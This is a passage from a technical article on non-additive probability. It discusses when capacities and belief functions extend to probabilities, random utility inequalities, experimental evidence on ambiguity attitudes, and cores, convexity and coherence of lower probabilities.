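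One explanation is that subjects take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". Another is that they take "and" to mean "either". One can distinguish them by offering a bet on the conjunction and then adding "Linda is a bank teller" to the winning conditions. The addition has value only on the first reading. The second reading also fits the original data poorly, because it makes the conjunction at least as likely as "Linda is active in the feminist movement", which most subjects ranked above the conjunction.

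### The same inequalities in random choice

Economists have met a version of the extension problem in data that contain no bets. A random choice rule gives the frequency with which someone picks each option from each menu. Economists ask whether one probability over complete rankings of the options can explain all these frequencies, assuming the person always picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. The states are the rankings, the measured events have the form "x is best in menu D", and their likelihoods are the observed frequencies.

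Suppose a café customer chooses coffee 50% of the time when there is one other drink, 45% when there are two and 25% when there are three. The other drinks are always equally likely to be chosen, whether or not coffee is available. These choices satisfy regularity, which means that adding a drink never makes another one more likely to be chosen. But no probability distribution over rankings of the drinks can produce them. Under such a distribution, coffee would rank above both tea and juice with probability 0.45, above both tea and water with probability 0.45, and above all three with probability 0.25. It would then rank above tea and at least one of the other two with probability 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.65, which is impossible because it ranks above tea with probability only 0.5.

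H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak found the general condition in 1960. For every menu D and every option x on it,

$$\sum_{C \supseteq D} (-1)^{|C \setminus D|}\,\rho_C(x) \;\ge\; 0,$$

where ρ_C(x) is the frequency of x in menu C. The sum is the probability that x beats everything else in D and loses to everything outside it. It is a mass, computed by Möbius inversion from the larger menus down. For coffee and tea it comes to 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.25 = −0.15. Block and Marschak proved that the inequalities are necessary, and Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that they are also sufficient.

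In *Non-Additive Random Utility Functions*, McClellon (2015) replaces the probability over rankings with a capacity. Such a capacity exists exactly when choices satisfy regularity, and it can always be chosen so that the capacities of disjoint events never sum to more than the capacity of their union. The customer's choices satisfy regularity, so they fit a capacity. The inequalities for smaller menus limit how monotone that capacity can be. With N options, violating an inequality for a menu of N − K options rules out every capacity that satisfies the total monotonicity inequalities for lists of K events. The coffee example has N = 4 and a violation for a menu of two, so any capacity that fits the choices must violate even the two-event inequality.

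At the top of this scale, McClellon proves that if a belief function over rankings reproduces the frequencies, so does some probability. The reason is the same as for families closed under complements. The frequencies for each menu sum to 1, so for each menu every focal element lies inside one of the events "x is best", "y is best" and so on, and its mass can move to any single ranking in that element.

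Menu choices can thus show that no probability fits someone's random tastes, but they can never show that a belief function describes those tastes better. This is because choice frequencies must sum to 1, so no belief is left uncommitted. Bets on Ellsberg's urn can provide such evidence, because a person may price separate bets on black and yellow at less in total than a single bet that wins on either color.

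### What people's prices look like

The usual choices in Ellsberg's problems are consistent with a totally monotone capacity, so they are a weak test of total monotonicity. Choices about unlikely events are a stronger test. If people overweight such events, the weights of disjoint events soon add up to more than the weight of their union, which total monotonicity rules out.

Tversky and Derek Koehler found such a pattern in judged probabilities. In their 1994 paper on support theory, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. They put heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" at 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The students had no money at stake, and the wording may partly explain the gap if "natural causes" didn't make them think of the specific causes it covers. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin accordingly list this research under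 misunderstandings of "or".

Prices avoid part of that problem, though they also reflect attitudes to risk. Craig Fox, Brett Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, addressed this by studying professional options traders, who priced gambles with known odds at their expected value. For these traders, the price of a bet on a future stock price, divided by the prize, directly measures the event's weight. Adding an event to a bet raised its price more when it made an impossible win possible, or a possible win certain, than when it only made a possible win more likely.

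The two effects violate different axioms, so someone who shows both effects violates both axioms. The first effect violates total monotonicity because an unlikely event is worth more alone than it adds to another bet. The second is compatible with total monotonicity but violates the dual inequality in Strong Monotonicity, under which an event can't add more to a broad bet than to a narrower one.

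Stephen Dimmock, Roy Kouwenberg, Olivia Mitchell and colleagues (2015) studied the question in a representative sample of Americans in *Estimating Ambiguity Preferences and Perceptions in Multiple Prior Models*. Respondents chose between a box of coloured balls in unknown proportions and a box with known odds, and the researchers adjusted the known odds to find the point of indifference. Attitudes to risk cancel out in this comparison. Some questions used ten colours, with either one or nine of them winning. Respondents tended to avoid the unknown box when winning was moderately or highly likely and to prefer it when winning was unlikely.

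A respondent who prefers the unknown box for one of the ten colours gives that colour a likelihood above 0.1. If the respondent treats all the colours alike, the ten likelihoods sum to more than 1, which violates even superadditivity and therefore total monotonicity. The survey asked about only one colour, so this symmetry is an assumption, but nothing in the question favours any colour.

Jaffray's criterion can produce this pattern from a belief function. As an illustration, put mass 0.06 on each of the ten colours and the remaining 0.4 on all of them together:

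| Winning colours | Price if α = 1 | Price if α = 0.7 | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.9 |

With these masses, a person with any α between 0.5 and 0.9 seeks ambiguity for one colour and avoids it for five. Dimmock and colleagues found that a rule of this type, which mixes the lowest and highest expected values over a set of probabilities, best explained choices about gains, and they rejected the rule that uses only the lowest. Totally monotone prices are a special case of the rejected rule, but a totally monotone description of the evidence, combined with partial pessimism, remains possible.

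*Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (2018), by Aurélien Baillon, Zhenxing Huang, Asli Selim and Peter Wakker, comes closest to testing the masses themselves. It divides the possible changes in the Amsterdam stock index into three ranges and measures likelihoods for each range and each pair of ranges. If s is the average for single ranges and c the average for pairs, the index of ambiguity aversion is b = 1 − c − s, and the index of insensitivity, the tendency to treat all likelihoods as similar, is a = 1 − 3(c − s).

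The insensitivity index a equals the mass of the whole space, 1 − 3c + 3s. The average mass of a pair is c − 2s, which equals (b − a)/2. Total monotonicity requires nonnegative masses, so a person can satisfy it only if 0 ≤ a ≤ b, which means her insensitivity is no greater than her aversion. For example, if the averages are 0.35 for single ranges and 0.6 for pairs, then a is 0.25 and b is 0.05. The average mass of a pair is then −0.1, so the condition fails.

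In the experiment, time pressure increased insensitivity (a) but left aversion (b) unchanged, which lowers the average mass of the pairs. Part of this effect may be noise, because someone who answers at random gives averages of about one half to both single ranges and pairs, which makes a equal to 1 and b equal to 0. Hurried answers could therefore fail the test without reflecting a settled attitude to ambiguity.

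## Weaker conditions that also secure a probability

A capacity that fails total monotonicity can still lie below a probability. Suppose each of the three firms has likelihood 0 on its own, each pair has likelihood a, and W has likelihood 1. A probability dominates this capacity exactly when it gives no firm more than 1 − a. Since the three firms' probabilities must sum to 1, such a probability exists exactly when 3(1 − a) is at least 1, which means a is at most 2/3. Total monotonicity fails when a is above 1/3, because the mass of W, 1 − 3a, is then negative.

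The core of a capacity v is the set of all probabilities that dominate it. The term comes from game theory, where the states are players, the events are coalitions, and v(A) is the share of a prize that coalition A can secure by itself. A division of the prize is in the core if every coalition A gets at least v(A).

### Balanced, exact and convex capacities

Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the condition for a nonempty core in the 1960s. Give each event a weight λ(A) ≥ 0 so that, for every state, the weights of the events containing it sum to 1. By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the core is nonempty exactly when every such choice of weights satisfies

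$$\sum_{A} \lambda(A)\,v(A) \;\le\; 1.$$

A capacity with this property is called balanced. If a probability p dominates v, then v must be balanced, because replacing v with p cannot lower the weighted sum, and the sum with p equals 1 since each state's probability is counted with total weight 1. Conversely, if v is balanced, some probability dominates it, by linear programming duality as in the direct test for an extension. For the three firms, the weights that matter are 1/2 on each pair, which give the condition 3a/2 ≤ 1.

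Balancedness rules out a sure loss for someone who only buys. Suppose Dana will pay v(A) for a ticket on A but won't necessarily sell one at that price. If her price a for each pair is 0.7, a customer can sell her half a ticket on each of the three pairs for a total of 1.05. The winner always belongs to two of the pairs, so she collects 1 and loses 0.05.

When the core is empty, one can relax the requirements until some probability meets them. *The Total Variation distance for comparing non-additive measures* (Nieto-Barba, Miranda and Montes, 2026) discusses two ways. The strong δ-core lowers every event's requirement by δ, and the weak δ-core lowers it by δ for each state in the event. If a is 0.7, the smallest δ that makes the core nonempty is 1/30 for the strong δ-core and 1/60 for the weak δ-core. At these values, each core contains only the probability that gives each firm 1/3.

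At a = 0.6, Dana can't face a guaranteed loss, but her prices still conflict. Tickets on {1, 2} and {1, 3} together cost her 1.2 and pay 2 if firm 1 wins and 1 otherwise. Since she gets at least 1 back either way, she is in effect paying 0.2 for a ticket on firm 1, which she values at 0.

A capacity v is exact if, for every event A, v(A) is the lowest probability that any member of the core assigns to A. At a = 0.6, every member of the core assigns each firm at least 0.2, so a capacity that assigns each firm 0 is not exact. Replacing each event's likelihood with its lowest probability in the core produces an exact capacity, which Nieto-Barba and colleagues call the natural extension.

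Dana's original tickets, at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, are an extreme case. Their inner extension fails the mass test, but its core contains only one probability, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The natural extension is therefore that probability, which fits her tickets.

A capacity is convex if it satisfies the two-event inequality for all events A and B. Equivalently, a state adds at least as much to a larger event as to a smaller event inside it. Shapley showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965), and later in *Cores of convex games* (1971), that the core of a convex capacity is nonempty and has an especially regular shape. We can find a member of the core by putting the states in any order and assigning each one a probability equal to the increase in v when it joins the states before it. If a is 0.4, the order 1, 2, 3 gives probabilities 0, 0.4 and 0.6.

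This method works because each state in an event A joins all the states it would join if A were built up alone, and possibly others. By convexity, it receives at least as much as it would add then, so p(A) ≥ v(A). An order that begins with the states of A gives p(A) = v(A), so every convex capacity is exact. The method fails at a = 0.6, where the order 1, 2, 3 gives the states 0, 0.6 and 0.4, leaving {1, 3} with only 0.4.

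These probabilities are the corners of the core. Their average over all orders is the Shapley value, which here gives each firm 1/3.

| Condition | Holds for a up to | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Totally monotone | 1/3 | nonnegative masses, and so a probability on the enlarged space of subsets |
| Convex | 1/2 | a dominating probability from every ordering of the states |
| Exact | 1/2 | for each event, a dominating probability that matches its likelihood |
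| Balanced | 2/3 | at least one dominating probability |

Each condition implies the ones below it. Convexity and exactness have the same limit here because they coincide on three states. If some member p of the core matches v on both A ∩ B and A ∪ B, then the two-event inequality follows:

$$v(A \cup B) + v(A \cap B) = p(A) + p(B) \ge v(A) + v(B).$$

Exactness guarantees a probability that matches v on either event, but perhaps not one that matches v on both. With three states, if neither A nor B contains the other, then their intersection is ∅ or their union is W, and every probability matches v on ∅ and W.

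Total monotonicity also makes the whole core easy to describe. For any capacity v, dividing each event's mass among its states can produce every probability that dominates v. *Dominance of capacities by k-additive belief functions* (Miranda, Grabisch and Gil, 2006) cites a result by Chateauneuf and Jaffray that all such divisions dominate v only if v is a belief function. At a = 0.4, for example, each pair has mass 0.4 and W has mass −0.2. If firm 1 receives all of W's mass and none of the pairs' mass, its "probability" is −0.2.

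### When a dominating probability is an extension

The earlier extension result for families closed under complements assumes a totally monotone capacity that agrees with the measured likelihoods, but any capacity that agrees with them and has a nonempty core is enough. A probability in the core dominates the capacity, so it must match the likelihoods of an event and its complement whenever they sum to 1.

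In the example with three judges, the inner extension has an empty core because weights of 1/2 on the three disagreements and 1 on {4} give each state a total weight of 1, while the weighted likelihoods sum to 1.2.

By the same reasoning, if the likelihoods of each event and its complement sum to 1, a nonempty core is enough to make v a probability. The majority rule, which gives each pair of firms likelihood 1, has a = 1 but an empty core.

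For families without complements, even total monotonicity may provide only a dominating probability, so weakening it can't secure an exact match.

### Lower bounds from three probabilities

Suppose three advisers give firms 1, 2 and 3 these probabilities, and Dana is sure that one adviser is right but doesn't know which:

$$\left(0, \tfrac38, \tfrac58\right), \qquad \left(\tfrac58, 0, \tfrac38\right), \qquad \left(\tfrac38, \tfrac58, 0\right).$$

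The numbers come from Halpern and Pucella's *Reasoning about Expectation* (2002). The lowest probability is 0 for each firm and 3/8 for each pair, so these bounds belong to the family above with a = 3/8. They are exact and convex, but the mass of W is −1/8.

Suppose a bet pays 1, 2 or 3 if firm 1, 2 or 3 wins. The advisers' expected payoffs are 21/8, 14/8 and 13/8, so the lowest is 13/8. Adding a fourth adviser with probabilities 5/8, 3/8 and 0 would not change the lower bound on any event's probability, but it would reduce the lowest expected payoff to 11/8.

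Halpern and Pucella connect this to the failure of total monotonicity, but it can also happen with a belief function. Replacing 3/8 with 1/4 and 5/8 with 3/4 gives a belief function that assigns mass 1/4 to each pair and to W. Adding the fourth adviser still lowers the minimum expected payoff, from 3/2 to 5/4. The minimum drops because the three advisers' probabilities are only part of the core. For any convex capacity, the lowest expected payoff over the whole core is the Choquet integral, which is 11/8 with the original numbers and 5/4 with the new ones.

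Even a totally monotone list of likelihoods can therefore leave out information about which probabilities are possible. De Finetti's theory of previsions, which *Uncertainty measures* (2021) reviews, avoids this by directly pricing bets with several payoffs. The probability of an event is then the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs. Walley's theory also prices bets directly, but gives each one a lower and an upper price.

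Replacing such bounds with a belief function loosens some of them or tightens others. Suppose Dana knows only that no firm's chance exceeds 0.6, so each pair has a lower bound of 0.4. Lowering the bounds on pairs to 1/3 gives a belief function, but it allows a firm's chance to reach 2/3. Keeping them at 0.4 requires her to put at least 0.2 of her belief on single firms, although nothing she knows favours any of them.

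*Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes a common rule for such cases, the least commitment principle, which is to choose the least informative belief function that meets the constraints, if one exists. None exists here, because Dana could put the 0.2 on firm 1 or on firm 2, and neither choice is less informative than the other.

### Knowing two events but not their overlap

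With four states, the bounds can fail even convexity. Suppose an urn contains red, blue, green and white balls. Half of them are red or blue, and a fifth are red or green. If t is the share of red balls, the four colours have shares

$$\left(t,\; 0.5 - t,\; 0.2 - t,\; 0.3 + t\right), \qquad 0 \le t \le 0.2.$$

The numbers are from Derr and Williamson (2023). *Systems of Precision* studies likelihoods on families closed under complements and disjoint unions. The lower bound for red is 0, reached when there are no red balls. The lower bound for "red, blue or green" is 0.5, reached when a fifth of the balls are red. No single value of t gives both. The two-event inequality fails for "red or blue" and "red or green" because their lower bounds add up to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which is more than the 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 for their union and intersection.

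These bounds are exact, since Derr and Williamson define them as the lowest values over all extensions. The inner extension gives blue a looser lower bound of 0, although at least 30% of the balls must be blue. It also gives "red or white" an upper bound of 1, although its upper bounds for red and white are only 0.2 and 0.5. Derr and Williamson prove that whenever an extension exists, the inner extension's bounds are never tighter than the exact ones.

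They also show that families of this type consist of overlapping algebras. In the urn, one algebra contains the event that the ball is red or blue, and the other contains the event that it is red or green. If such a family contains two events, it contains their union exactly when it contains their intersection.

If a capacity is exact, the events whose lower and upper bounds are equal form a family closed under complements and disjoint unions. Derr and Williamson prove this under weaker conditions. They require only that, for disjoint events, the lower bounds sum to at most the lower bound of the union and the upper bounds sum to at least the upper bound of the union.

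Convexity imposes more structure. Suppose A and B each have a definite probability, so that each event and its complement have likelihoods that sum to 1. Applying the two-event inequality to A and B, and then to their complements, gives

$$\big[v(A \cup B) + v(\overline{A \cup B})\big] + \big[v(A \cap B) + v(\overline{A \cap B})\big] \;\ge\; 2,$$

where a bar marks a complement. Neither bracket can exceed 1, so both equal 1, and the union and intersection have definite probabilities too. For convex capacities, the events with definite probabilities therefore form an algebra. A convex capacity can't represent someone who knows the chances of A and B but not of their overlap. In the urn, any convex capacity that matched the known shares would have to be a probability.

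Uncertainty about the overlap also affects conditional probabilities. If the ball is red or blue, the chance that it is red lies between 0 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Derr and Williamson note that here Dempster's rule gives the same answer as updating each probability separately, because the chance of "red or blue" is known. The two rules disagreed about the three prisoners because the chance that the guard names Carl could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3.

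### Coherence or total monotonicity

In Walley's terms, balanced capacities avoid sure loss and exact capacities are coherent. He treats coherence as the basic standard for lower bounds. If Dana's prices are incoherent, they already commit her to paying more for some ticket than she says she would, as happens when a = 0.6. When a = 0.4, her prices are coherent but not totally monotone, so requiring total monotonicity would force her to change prices that contain no mistake.

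Derr and Williamson prove that likelihoods on a family closed under complements and disjoint unions can be extended to a probability if and only if they are coherent in Walley's sense. They connect this condition to Horn and Tarski's criterion, which Walley's book doesn't mention. Coherence is thus the natural standard for extending measured likelihoods of this kind.

Petturiti and Vantaggi's betting argument for total monotonicity needs stronger assumptions. Tickets pay only if the information that arrives guarantees the event, and Dana's opponent can trade in either direction at her price. At a = 0.4, a customer can then sell her tickets on the three pairs for 1.2, buy a ticket on W for 1, and take tickets on the single firms for nothing:

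| What they learn | Customer pays | Customer collects |
|---|---|---|
| The winner | 2 | 2 |
| Only that one of two firms won | 1 | 1 |
| Only that some firm won | 0 | 1 |

He keeps at least 0.2 in every case, but only because Dana gives away the single-firm tickets. Under Walley's interpretation she would refuse, since being unwilling to pay for a ticket doesn't mean she would give it away. If she only buys, partial resolution creates no new sure losses, because her tickets pay at least as much when the winner is revealed as when she learns only that it belongs to some group of firms. Balancedness is therefore still enough to protect her.

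Petturiti and Vantaggi's argument therefore supports total monotonicity when v(A) is both a buying and a selling price and the final information may be incomplete. Shafer's evidential reading also supports it, because the masses are then portions of belief. Neither argument applies to someone who only wants the tightest lower bounds on an unknown probability.

Conditions stronger than coherence also make computation easier, and convexity already provides much of this benefit. Nieto-Barba and colleagues measure the distance between two probabilities by their largest difference on any event. They prove that, for two convex capacities, the smallest distance between members of their cores equals the largest gap between the lower bound of one and the upper bound of the other on a single event. If a is 0.4 and a forecaster gives the firms 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the smallest distance is 0.2, because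 the forecaster gives {2, 3} a chance of 0.2 and Dana gives it at least 0.4. The equality can fail for capacities that are exact but not convex.

*Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026) also works with convex capacities. It looks for the highest entropy among the probabilities in the core, where entropy measures how spread out a probability is. Belief functions have a further advantage if only a few events have positive mass, because one can compute any likelihood from those few masses.

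Total monotonicity doesn't make every related problem easy either. Grabisch and Lorenzini study games in which players divide an uncertain prize and value their shares with the Choquet integral. If all players have the same probability over the states, comparing expected values determines whether a division is in the core. If they instead share a belief function, passing the corresponding comparison is sufficient but not necessary for a division to be in the core.
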